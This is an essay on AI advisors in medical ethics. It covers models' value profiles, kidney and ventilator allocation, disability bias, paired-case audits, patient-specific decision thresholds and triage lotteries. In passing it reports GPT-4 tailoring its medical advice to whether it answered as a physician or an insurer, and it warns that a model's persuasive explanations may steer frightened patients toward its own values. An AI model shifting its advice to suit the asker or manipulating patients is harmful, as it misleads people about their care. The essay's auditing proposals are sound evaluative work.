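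The choices also varied with who was deciding. In an analysis of three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high for decisions made by an individual, such as the patient, as for those made by a committee, and 3.7 times as high for those made by a medical team. Choices of benefit showed a similar pattern.

Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias," but they compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case. About 91% of the answers to justice cases came from cases with a committee, so autonomy probably conflicted with justice far more often in committee cases than in individual ones. Suppose a model picks autonomy over justice 30% of the time and autonomy over benefit 60% of the time, whoever decides. If every committee case sets autonomy against justice and every individual case sets it against benefit, the odds of choosing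 autonomy will be 3.5 times as high in the individual cases, even though the decision-maker had no effect.

The two studies' findings conflict on basic points. Justice came first for all 11 models in the rare-disease cases, but for only three of the 12 in VALUEPRISM, where benefit usually came first. The rare-disease models gave autonomy more weight than benefit, while 11 of the 12 VALUEPRISM models did the reverse. Zhao and colleagues also found little difference between models, whereas Chandak and colleagues found very different profiles.

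Some of this conflict may come from the statistics. The VALUEPRISM models agreed with one another on 60% to 92% of the cases, and the formula for shares can turn a few different answers into a large difference in profile. The instructions also differed. VALUEPRISM told each model to act as an experienced physician advising a patient, which may favor benefit. The rare-disease prompt assigned no role, and many of its cases asked what a committee should do. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same models both sets of cases with the same instructions. Until then, a buyer shouldn't assume that a profile from either study will hold for the hospital's own cases.

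### Choosing between two kidney patients

Both studies are mostly about the care of one patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares nine older models with members of the public on shortage decisions. Each question described two patients and one available kidney.

The models usually agreed with the majority when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less when the patients differed in several ways. People tended to put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A rule with no exceptions is worrying in an allocation tool because a single fact about a patient can outweigh everything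 else.

The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, which people did fairly often. Training smaller models on 3,960 human decisions helped them predict people's choices, raising one model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. But a simple decision tree reached 78%, and the retrained models still missed more than three-quarters of the answers where a person was undecided.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study, seems to contradict the finding about coin flips. It describes two patients who need a kidney, one of whom has drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. People and models gave almost the same answer about whether that patient was responsible for the behavior. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while most models chose at random. Models with extended reasoning favored the patient without that history only 9.4% of the time, and models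 without it did so 24.7% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues got the same result with several wordings of the random option, including "flip a coin." They think their result differs from the earlier study's because the patients in their cases were otherwise identical and the behavior had no effect on the medical outlook. In the earlier study, a model may have treated drinking as a sign of how well the kidney would do. The newer models may also behave differently.

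Disagreeing with the public isn't necessarily a fault, since many ethicists would also refuse to ration by blame. But a model may give a characteristic no weight when it is obviously the only difference between patients, yet give it weight when it is one detail in a long record. The same could be true of disability, so a buyer's test needs realistic records as well as bare comparisons.

### Disability bias in medical advice

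Researchers have tested disability bias less directly than a hospital would want. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) comes closest to testing a real decision. It compared how models, physicians and psychologists judged the amount of support people needed. Physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning about equally, but physicians were less likely to conclude that someone needed constant or long-term help. The models' decisions resembled the physicians'. Most models took "the ability to live independently" to mean eating, washing, dressing and moving about, so they could overrate the abilities of a disabled person who can do all of these but can't communicate or deal with other people, and deny that person support.

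Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports a study of AI-written stories in which characters with intellectual disabilities were supervised more and had less say in decisions than other characters. The study looked at stories rather than medical advice, and the researchers used another AI to look for the bias. Still, a model with this bias might address its advice to a carer even when the patient could make the decision.

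The wording of a medical record can also affect what a model recommends. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on notes with and without stigmatizing language, and all nine recommended less intensive treatment when the notes contained it. The study was not specifically about disability, but a person with a lifelong disability often has a long record written by many people, any of whom may have been dismissive. Removing the diagnosis from the record would leave any such remarks in place.

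Bias can also lead to more treatment, so a hospital that looked only for undertreatment would miss some of it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social details. The models recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black or homeless, without a medical reason, and recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

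Newer or larger models are not automatically safer. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of general, non-medical questions, found that larger models were more sensitive to signs that the user was disabled and more likely to make biased guesses about them. None of these studies took a realistic patient record, changed only whether the patient had a disability, and measured whether the model still recommended life-saving treatment, but a hospital can run that test itself.

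### A paired-case test

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template. The researchers gave ten models real emergency cases involving children and asked for an urgency rating from 1 to 5. They then added one phrase, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter," without changing the symptoms, and checked whether the rating changed. Although the instructions told the models to ignore such details, one general-purpose model changed its rating 16% of the time. A version the researchers had trained on triage cases did so 5% of the time. Larger models and specialist medical models were not consistently more stable.

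A hospital should therefore not rely on an instruction to ignore disability. It also needs to check the model's accuracy separately from its consistency, since a model that rated every child 3 would never change its answer.

Aljohani and colleagues didn't include disability, but a hospital can add it. The hospital takes about 100 of its past cases, removes identifying details, and writes versions of each case that differ in one respect, such as a disability. Doctors who know the disability should confirm that it doesn't affect survival in that case, and disabled people should check that the description is realistic.

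| What changes | What should happen | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| A disability that doesn't affect the outcome | The recommendation and the predicted survival stay the same | The model recommends less treatment, or brings up hospice or do-not-resuscitate orders more often |
| The patient's stated wishes | At the bedside, the advice changes when the patient refuses a treatment or asks for one that could work | The advice stays the same, or changes less for disabled patients |
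| Who is asking: the patient, a doctor or an insurer | The wording may change, but the facts, risks and options stay the same | The predicted survival changes, or a reasonable option disappears |

Changing the asker is worth testing because GPT-4's advice on growth hormone depended on whether it answered as the boy's physician or his insurer. In a shortage, a patient's refusal should still change the result, but asking more insistently shouldn't move a patient up the line.

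Testers should also combine the first two changes, which gives four versions of each case. Suppose the model recommends a ventilator for 95% of nondisabled patients who want one and 70% of disabled patients who want one, but for only 5% of either group when they refuse. The model follows refusals equally often in both groups but gives less weight to a disabled patient's request. Testing disability and wishes separately could miss this.

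The hospital should test the product exactly as staff will use it, with the vendor's instructions in place, and run each version about ten times because answers can vary at random. Even a model set to avoid randomness can answer differently the second time, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, ran 500 cases twice with identical settings to measure this variation. Adding an irrelevant phrase, such as the color of the patient's car, also helps show how often any extra detail changes the answer.

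Reviewers should then count the changes in each direction. If adding a disability leads to less treatment in ten of 100 cases and more treatment in another ten, the average change is zero, but the model is unreliable in a fifth of the cases. If the answer changes in 12 cases and ten of those changes are toward less treatment, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If each change were equally likely to go either way, ten or more would go toward less treatment only about 2% of the time.

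A single pair of cases can be serious enough to act on. If the model repeatedly recommends a ventilator for one patient and comfort care for another who differs only in using a wheelchair, the hospital should stop using the model for such decisions until someone finds the cause, even if the average difference across all pairs is small. Finding no harmful changes is weaker evidence, because even if none appears in 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

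These results apply only to the version tested. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran VALUEPRISM on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. Autonomy's share had risen from 6.1% to 12.0%, justice's had fallen from 14.2% to 5.9%, and the usual recommendation had changed in six of the 50 cases. The newer model was just inside the physicians' range, while the older one had been outside it. A hospital should therefore require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, its instructions or its settings, and to keep the old version running until the hospital has repeated the test on the new one.

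## Weighing the patient's values against the metrics

Testing an AI advisor can show how much weight it gives a patient's wishes, but can't establish whether that weight is right. The right weight depends on whether anyone else needs the same treatment. When nobody does, the patient's values should largely determine the recommendation, but software has often calculated it without using those values.

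### Value-flexible AI

In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival. Some patients with terminal cancer would rather have a shorter, more comfortable life, but the product ranked treatments as if everyone wanted the longest one, and the colors did not show this.

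Doctors could still discuss the list with patients, but McDougall thought this would come too late, because patients would be reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's priorities. McDougall instead proposed *value-flexible* AI, which takes each patient's values as an input and ranks treatments accordingly.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that Watson only gives advice, and that the doctor and patient still make the decision. Di Nucci also expected machine learning to handle patients' individual values better than overworked oncologists do, but worried that adding the patient's views to the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answered that such systems bring both risks and opportunities.

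Watson's advice was never purely medical, since calling a treatment "recommended" already involves a judgment about what patients should want. The worry about opacity is more serious. If a program blends evidence and values into one ranking, a patient who sees palliative care at the top can't tell whether it is there because chemotherapy rarely works or because of an answer on a questionnaire. Showing the medical evidence and the values separately would meet both McDougall's complaint and Di Nucci's.

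### Decision thresholds

In 2022, Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and two colleagues argued that medical AI should not apply the same decision threshold to every patient, using breast cancer screening as their example. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but sends more healthy women for biopsies. Women differ over whether they would rather risk an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer, so no single threshold suits all of them. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) suggests that the threshold might be 90% for someone who most wants to avoid unnecessary treatment, and lower for someone who most fears a missed cancer.

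Birch and colleagues would give patients a short questionnaire about such risks. The doctor could then apply the answers to the raw probability, or the software could use them to suggest a personal threshold for the doctor to review. According to Stanford HAI, patient groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected any version that left the doctor out.

The proposal has practical problems, most of which its authors acknowledged. A questionnaire's wording can influence the answers. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have harmed them. Some patients have no preference, so the software needs a default, which a busy clinic could easily end up using for everyone.

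### The same odds, three different answers

Doctors have had a formal way of setting thresholds since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and a simple version of it works for intensive care. Suppose a patient will die without treatment. Let *p* be the chance that treatment saves them, *u* the value of surviving, and *c* the burden of treatment that fails, such as weeks of tubes and sedation before death. Treatment is worthwhile on average if *p* × *u* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

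treat if *p* > *c* ÷ (*u* + *c*)

The table applies this rule when the patient has a 25% chance of survival.

| Whose values | *u* | *c* | Threshold | Advice at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public's weight for the patient's state of health | 0.4 | 0.2 | 33% | Don't treat |
| The patient's own | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | Treat |
| Another patient's, who dreads intensive care | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% | Don't treat |

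The advice to the first patient reverses when their own rating replaces the public's, although their medical condition is the same. An advisor with a built-in threshold of 33% would recommend against treating someone who has good reason to want treatment. The patient who dreads intensive care values life just as highly but still declines treatment, so a program that used only patients' ratings of their lives would wrongly recommend it.

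Only the ratio between *u* and *c* affects the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, which implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A clinician can use the same logic without asking patients to put a number on their lives, by asking, "What is the smallest chance of surviving this at which you would still want to try?" A patient who says "one in five" values survival at four times the burden of failed treatment.

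Some people can't answer such a question, and Yu and colleagues warn that the way information is presented affects the values people express. The clinician should therefore mention both the 25 patients in 100 who survive and the 75 who die, and treat the answer as the start of a conversation. The formula also assumes that people care about the average result, but a patient who would take any chance, however small, or who hates to risk losing a peaceful death, isn't making a mistake.

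If a patient refuses treatment because they dread months on a ventilator, the doctor could offer a ten-day trial with good pain relief and a promise to stop. That might lower *c* from 0.5 to 0.2 and the threshold from 36% to 18%. The doctor would need to explain that a shorter trial may also lower the chance of success. If the patient still refuses, the doctor should accept that decision. For a patient like C, who did not want the life ahead of her, *u* is zero or less, and no chance of survival is high enough to justify treatment.

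### How a fixed recommendation helps some patients and harms others

Suppose 100 patients would die without treatment and 30 of them would survive with it. An advisor recommends treatment for 60 patients, including 27 of those 30. *Decision curve analysis*, a method for judging whether a prediction is useful, counts each survivor as 1 and, for each failed treatment, subtracts the threshold divided by one minus the threshold.

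| Smallest chance the patients would accept | Cost of each failed treatment | Score if doctors follow the advisor | Score if doctors treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1/2 | 27 − 33/2 = 10.5 | 30 − 70/2 = −5 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 27 − 33/19 = 25.3 | 30 − 70/19 = 26.3 |

The advisor is very useful to patients who would want at least a one-in-three chance, but patients who would accept a one-in-20 chance would do slightly better if the doctors ignored it. A vendor who reports a single accuracy figure hides this difference.

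*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the method requires only a reasonable range of thresholds, not a full set of values for every outcome. It also describes a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and so did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk. A buyer can ask for the same comparison across the thresholds that local patients hold.

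### What a single number leaves out

How much a patient values survival may depend on something that no standard form covers. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live, and wants to be there for her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm that maximizes QALYs recommends palliative care. To Alice, four more months might be worth little and seven might be worth almost anything, and no weight for a year of life can express that difference.

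A longer questionnaire won't solve this. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that one covering everything patients care about would be impractical, and that the answers might soon be out of date. A patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering might change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

They propose adding a second program that explains what a patient would have to value for the recommendation to be right. In Alice's case, it might say that palliative care is better because chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and make her feel worse. Alice can see that this argument overlooks her granddaughter, and choose chemotherapy.

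This is a good way to reveal a hidden assumption, but the explanation may not describe how the first program reached its recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues think a sound argument that the patient can check is enough. But a language model can write a persuasive argument for almost any reasonable treatment, as GPT-4 did when it answered as an insurer. A frightened patient who was less sure of her priorities than Alice might adopt the values in the explanation. A safer design would state the assumptions behind every reasonable option, including the options the advisor ranks lower.

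### Two patients and one ventilator

A shortage changes how the patient's values should count. Suppose patients A and B both need the last ventilator and will die without it. Each would live ten more years if they survived. With it, A has a 50% chance of survival and a disability with a public weight of 0.5. B has a 40% chance and a public weight of 0.9. But A rates life with the disability at 0.9.

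| Rule | A | B | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize QALYs, using public weights | 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.4 × 10 × 0.9 = 3.6 | B |
| Maximize near-term survival | 50% | 40% | A |
| Maximize QALYs, using A's own rating | 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 3.6 | A |
| Hold a lottery among patients with a reasonable chance | Even chance | Even chance | Either |
| Ask who wants it, then rank by near-term survival | 50%, if A wants it | 40%, if B wants it | A, unless A declines |

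Because ventilators are scarce, A's rating could take one away from B, who has just as much at stake. If there were plenty, the rating would affect only A.

### Maximizing benefit

In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) describe how triage would work if its only aim were to do the most good, though they do not claim that this is the only moral consideration. Everyone's well-being would count equally, and doctors would consider how many people they could save, for how long, and with what quality of life. This approach, like Persad's, would favor patients with a better chance of recovery because this saves more lives.

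That is a strong argument for considering the chance of survival, but it doesn't extend to quality of life. Ten patients like A would yield five survivors and 25 QALYs, while ten like B would yield four survivors and 36 QALYs. Preferring patients like B means letting an extra person die for a higher QALY total. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* notes that triage plans often aim at "utility" without settling whether all years of life count equally. In this example, the answer to that question determines who gets the ventilator.

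In *Disability, discrimination and death*, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014) defend quality weights with an analogy. Suppose a surgeon could save a baby with either of two techniques, one of which would leave the baby with cerebral palsy and cognitive impairment. The surgeon should clearly use the other. They argue that if quality of life is a reason to choose between two treatments for one baby, it is also a reason to choose between two babies.

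John Harris rejects that step because two patients can want to live equally strongly. Wilkinson and Savulescu reply that on this view a doctor should also ignore the odds of survival, and toss a coin between a patient with a 1% chance and one with a 100% chance. The reply works against Harris, but not against a planner who counts survival and ignores quality of life, because that planner can reject the coin toss on the grounds that it would leave fewer people alive.

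Wilkinson and Savulescu's hardest case involves two babies who need a ventilator for life. One has a rare condition that disrupts breathing during sleep, and will be able to run, talk and go to school during the day. The other has the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, and will probably lose the ability to move anything except the eyes. Wilkinson and Savulescu acknowledge that French children with this disease communicate, learn and form relationships. They would still save the first baby if the costs, odds and expected lifespans were the same, partly because the second baby's life might contain more suffering than good.

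Many people would reluctantly agree. But A, unlike a baby, can say what their life is like. When a patient says their life is worth living, there is much less reason to fear that saving them would harm them, so the argument is much weaker for adults who can speak for themselves.

Wilkinson and Savulescu also quote the philosopher Dan Brock's objection that giving weight to a disability in this way conflicts with the equal moral worth of persons. They answer that doctors would be ranking treatments, not people, and would save both patients if they could. This may describe the doctors' motives accurately, but A would still have good reason to feel disrespected. A would lose the ventilator, despite having the better chance of survival, because strangers think poorly of life with A's disability.

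Wilkinson and Savulescu themselves give some weight to equality. They would usually ignore modest differences in quality of life, and they accept that planners should perhaps consider whether a rule reinforces the belief that disabled lives are worth less. Savulescu and colleagues also concede that comparing people's well-being is difficult. They suggest using a cutoff such as permanent unconsciousness instead of calculating QALYs for each patient.

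That cutoff would treat A and B alike, and it has a reasonable basis, since a permanently unconscious patient can't experience any benefit from living longer. Some families would disagree on religious grounds, and an American hospital would need legal advice because federal officials accept a narrower idea of futility. Savulescu and colleagues also suggest that a health system under severe pressure might ventilate only patients expected to live at least five years with a normal quality of life. That version could exclude A, so a cutoff can be as harsh as a QALY calculation even though it avoids the arithmetic.

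### Counting only near-term survival

Ranking by near-term survival gives A the ventilator and saves the most lives if the predictions are right. Its main drawback is that it ignores how long people live afterwards. Wilkinson and Savulescu ask whether we should toss a coin between a baby who would live for a week and one who would live to old age. Most triage plans avoid that result by also considering whether a patient is likely to die soon after discharge. But a patient with two years to live can still go ahead of one with 40, and people who care about total years of life will find that hard to accept.

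In practice, the loss may be small, judging by the Rochester simulation in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*.

The rule also needs a way to handle small differences. Wilkinson and Savulescu conclude that patients with a 22% and a 20% chance of survival should have equal chances of treatment, because doctors can't predict survival that precisely. Whether 50% and 40% are different enough depends on how accurate the score is. If a hospital's past patients with those two predictions survived at nearly the same rate, A has no real advantage over B.

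### Using patients' own ratings

Replacing the public's weight with A's own would give patients a strong reason to exaggerate, although it seems to respect A's account and, in this example, produces the right answer for anyone who wants the likelier survivor treated. A needs a rating above 0.72 to beat B's 3.6 QALYs, so A would lose the ventilator by honestly answering 0.7.

Once patients or their families understood this, most would say 1.0. The scores would then be 5 for A and 4 for B, the same order as ranking by survival alone. The ratings would affect only patients who had been modest or truthful. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that patients might instead understate their health when a worse rating would help their group win funding.

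A hospital gives patients an incentive to exaggerate how much they like their life when it makes their answer affect their place in line. This is no reason to distrust patients at the bedside, because they gain nothing by exaggerating when they are deciding about their own treatment.

Honest ratings would also be unfair. Someone might rate their life at 0.6 because they are lonely, in pain or living in bad housing, and still want very much to live. They would then get lower priority than someone with a more comfortable life. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* reports that members of the public hesitated to use quality of life partly because it depends on people's social and economic situation. Some suggested using it only as a last resort to break ties.

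A rating of 0.9 may also mean different things to different people. *Whom should we ask?* reviews the long dispute over whether patients or the public give the more accurate values. Economists need some answer to that question when they decide what to fund, but a triage officer who uses no ratings does not.

### Holding a lottery

*Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* quotes the philosopher John Broome's view that randomness can bring "some fairness into an inherently unfair situation." Patients A and B will both die without the ventilator, and B has slightly worse odds through no fault of their own. A lottery gives B a chance and doesn't require anyone to judge either life.

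The number of additional deaths depends on how different the patients are. The table shows how many people would survive, on average, among 100 pairs of patients with one ventilator per pair.

| Method | Chances of 50% and 40% | Chances of 90% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat the likelier survivor | 50 | 90 |
| Equal lottery | 45 | 55 |
| Lottery weighted by chance of survival | 46 | 77 |

In the weighted lottery, A would have a 56% chance of getting the ventilator and B a 44% chance. The lottery saves only slightly more lives than a coin toss when the patients have similar chances of survival. It saves many more when their chances are very different, though still 13 fewer than always treating the patient more likely to survive.

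Losing five lives in 100 pairs for the sake of equal chances is defensible, and if the difference in the patients' scores doesn't reflect a real difference in prognosis, the lottery loses no lives. Thirty-five seems far too many to lose. Requiring a minimum chance of survival doesn't prevent losses that large, because a hospital that admits everyone above 15% to the lottery would still treat a 90% chance and a 20% chance alike.

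It is better to hold lotteries only among patients with similar chances. *Lottery or Triage?* reports that a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended this approach early in the pandemic. A hospital needs to fix the groups in advance. If it instead called any two patients tied when their chances were within, say, eight points, a patient at 50% would tie with one at 44%, who would tie with one at 38%, but the first and last would be too far apart to tie. Fixed groups avoid this problem, although they treat some patients near the boundaries arbitrarily.

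Treating whoever comes first is not an adequate substitute for a lottery. *Beyond Individual Triage*, which is mainly about sharing ventilators between regions, points out that the two are equivalent only if everyone is equally likely to need the ventilator first. People who fall ill early, live near a hospital or have someone to drive them there would have an advantage.

### Letting patients decide whether to take part

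Under the most defensible rule, patients use their own values to decide whether they want the ventilator, but those values don't affect their rank. The hospital asks everyone who can answer, ranks those who want treatment by their chance of near-term survival, and holds a lottery among those with similar chances. A goes first if the score can reliably distinguish a 50% chance from a 40% chance. Otherwise, A and B draw lots. If A declines, B gets the ventilator.

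This rule gives patients control without requiring them to prove that their lives are good. It also avoids assigning ventilators to people who would refuse them. Suppose 100 patients need ventilators, only 60 are available, and 15 of the 60 highest-ranked patients would decline after a proper conversation. Asking first frees those 15 ventilators for patients who want them.

One objection is that the rule doesn't account for how strongly people want to live. B might be only half willing to try, while A is desperate to see a child grow up. But a hospital can't measure desperation reliably, and trying would favor patients with articulate and persistent families. B can still decline, and the clinician should make sure B knows this, without mentioning that somebody else is waiting.

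Patients who set conditions are harder to rank. Suppose A will accept the ventilator for only three weeks, which lowers A's chance of survival from 50% to 38%. Using the lower figure would put B ahead and give patients a reason to hide their limits until they had a ventilator. It is probably better to rank everyone by their chance of survival with the usual course of treatment, and stop A's treatment when A asks. This would mean about two fewer survivors in every 100 such pairs, which seems acceptable if it keeps patients' answers honest, though a hospital where many patients set short limits might need to reconsider.

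The rule also gives staff a reason to encourage refusals. Separating the conversation from the triage decision reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

Donor livers may justify an exception, since the British patient groups want a poor quality of life to count as a sign of need. Patients could exaggerate their symptoms too, but clinicians can check some symptoms against the medical record. The case for ignoring quality of life is strongest when everyone in line will die soon without treatment.

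### When the dispute is about coverage

Wilkinson and Savulescu quote an editorial that Wilkinson wrote with a colleague on whether a health system should pay for long-term ventilation for babies with severe spinal muscular atrophy. An old estimate put the cost at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The average quality-of-life weight for the disease group, based on caregivers' reports, was 0.36. The editorial used 0.11 for the most severe form, which gave a cost of about $900,000 per QALY. A parent who campaigns for disabled children wrote to ask whether this was discrimination.

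The choice of weight greatly changes the cost per QALY. At $100,000 a year, a weight of 0.36 gives about $278,000 per QALY, and a weight of 0.9 gives about $111,000. Even a weight of 1 gives $100,000, well above what Britain's NICE normally accepts. A health system that refuses to pay should give the price as its reason, and it need not publish a low weight for the children's lives.

### A procedure for an AI advisor

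These arguments lead to different instructions for different uses of the same software.

| | Bedside | Shortage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the advisor shows | One patient's chances with each treatment and without any | Near-term survival for everyone who wants the treatment | Costs and benefits for a class of patients, under more than one measure |
| What the patient's account can change | Whether to treat, how, and for how long | Whether the patient takes part, and when treatment stops | Whether there are grounds for an exception |
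| Whose values set the threshold | The patient's | Those in the published triage rule | Those the payer has published |
| Who is accountable | The treating clinician | A named triage officer | A named official |

The advisor should first establish which decision the user faces and whom the advice is for. When there is no shortage, advice about one patient should not mention other patients' needs. If the advisor can't tell whether there is a shortage, it should ask and withhold any ranking until someone answers. The hospital, not the software, should decide when the shortage rules apply.

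The advisor should then show the chance of survival separately from anything about quality of life. For a patient with a 25% chance, it might report that about 25 in 100 similar patients leave the hospital alive and 75 die, along with the margin of error and the number of patients in the data who had the same disability. At the bedside, a description of life after treatment should appear in another part of the screen and draw on accounts from people who live that way, but a triage officer shouldn't see that description.

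In non-emergency care, the patient's account should come before the recommendation. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, a guide to shared decision making, describes a conversation in which the clinician explains the illness, asks what matters most to the patient, and only then compares the options. An AI advisor that shows its recommendation on the first screen reverses this order.

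Any threshold should come with an explanation of whose values it reflects. For the patient whose state of health has a public weight of 0.4, the advisor could report: "Treatment is recommended if the chance of survival is above 33%. This assumes that surviving is worth twice the burden of failed treatment. The patient has not been asked." Once the patient answers, their own threshold should replace the default. A language model has no visible threshold to report, so the hospital has to estimate its priorities by testing it on paired cases.

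The record should preserve disagreements and the reasons for them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them.

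Others have proposed that the doctor should defer to the AI, overrule it or ask another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of these is always right, because the best response depends on the kind of disagreement, and both the doctor and the AI may be partly right. A second specialist may help determine whether such a small clot is dangerous, but can't decide for the patient how much risk of bleeding is acceptable. The record should therefore show whether people disagree about the facts, the values or both. Such a record would also help a doctor who later has to explain why they set the AI's advice aside, because legal scholars are still working out who is liable in such cases, as Yu and colleagues note.

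Contested cases need review by someone with the authority to change the outcome. At the bedside, this might be a senior clinician or an ethics consultant, and the patient should usually keep receiving treatment during the review. In a shortage, an appeal has to be quick, and someone who took no part in the original decision should hear it. An appeal can correct a wrong score, points added for a stable disability, or a refusal of treatment wrongly attributed to the patient. It shouldn't reopen the triage rule for one family, because the next patient would then lose a ventilator to whoever argued best. If the hospital doesn't reassign ventilators already in use, it should hear appeals before assigning one, or give a patient who wins an appeal priority for the next one.

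### Signs that the procedure is failing

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a test from research on patient decision aids. It measures *value-congruence*, or how well people's treatment choices match their values. If 50 patients said they would refuse long-term ventilation and 15 of them are on it three months later, the hospital needs to find out whether those 15 changed their minds or their wishes were ignored.

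A poor match between patients' stated values and the AI advisor's recommendations is stronger evidence of failure than a good match is of success, because patients who see a confident recommendation may adjust their stated values to fit it. The hospital should record what patients want before they see the recommendation and ask again afterwards. If their answers often move toward the recommendation, the advisor may be influencing patients instead of informing them.

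Another warning sign is a rise in refusals when beds run short. Suppose 20 of 200 seriously ill patients decline intensive care in a quiet month and 50 of 200 decline it during a surge. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance. The surge patients may have been sicker, so reviewers should compare people with similar predicted survival. If the gap remains, reviewers should ask the patients and families how staff presented the choice.

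The advisor's records can reveal other failures. If 90% of bedside recommendations still use the default threshold, most patients' values never reached the software. If the disagreement log is empty, staff are probably not filling it in. Reviewers should also check whether remarks about quality of life appear in the files triage officers see, and whether successful appeals come mainly from families with lawyers or medical training.

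For bedside decisions, the hospital can respond to most of these problems by turning off the recommendations and leaving the survival estimates on, provided those estimates are accurate. Clinicians would still have the information they need to talk with the patient. In a shortage, staff still need a rule, so they should switch to the backup the hospital prepared in advance.
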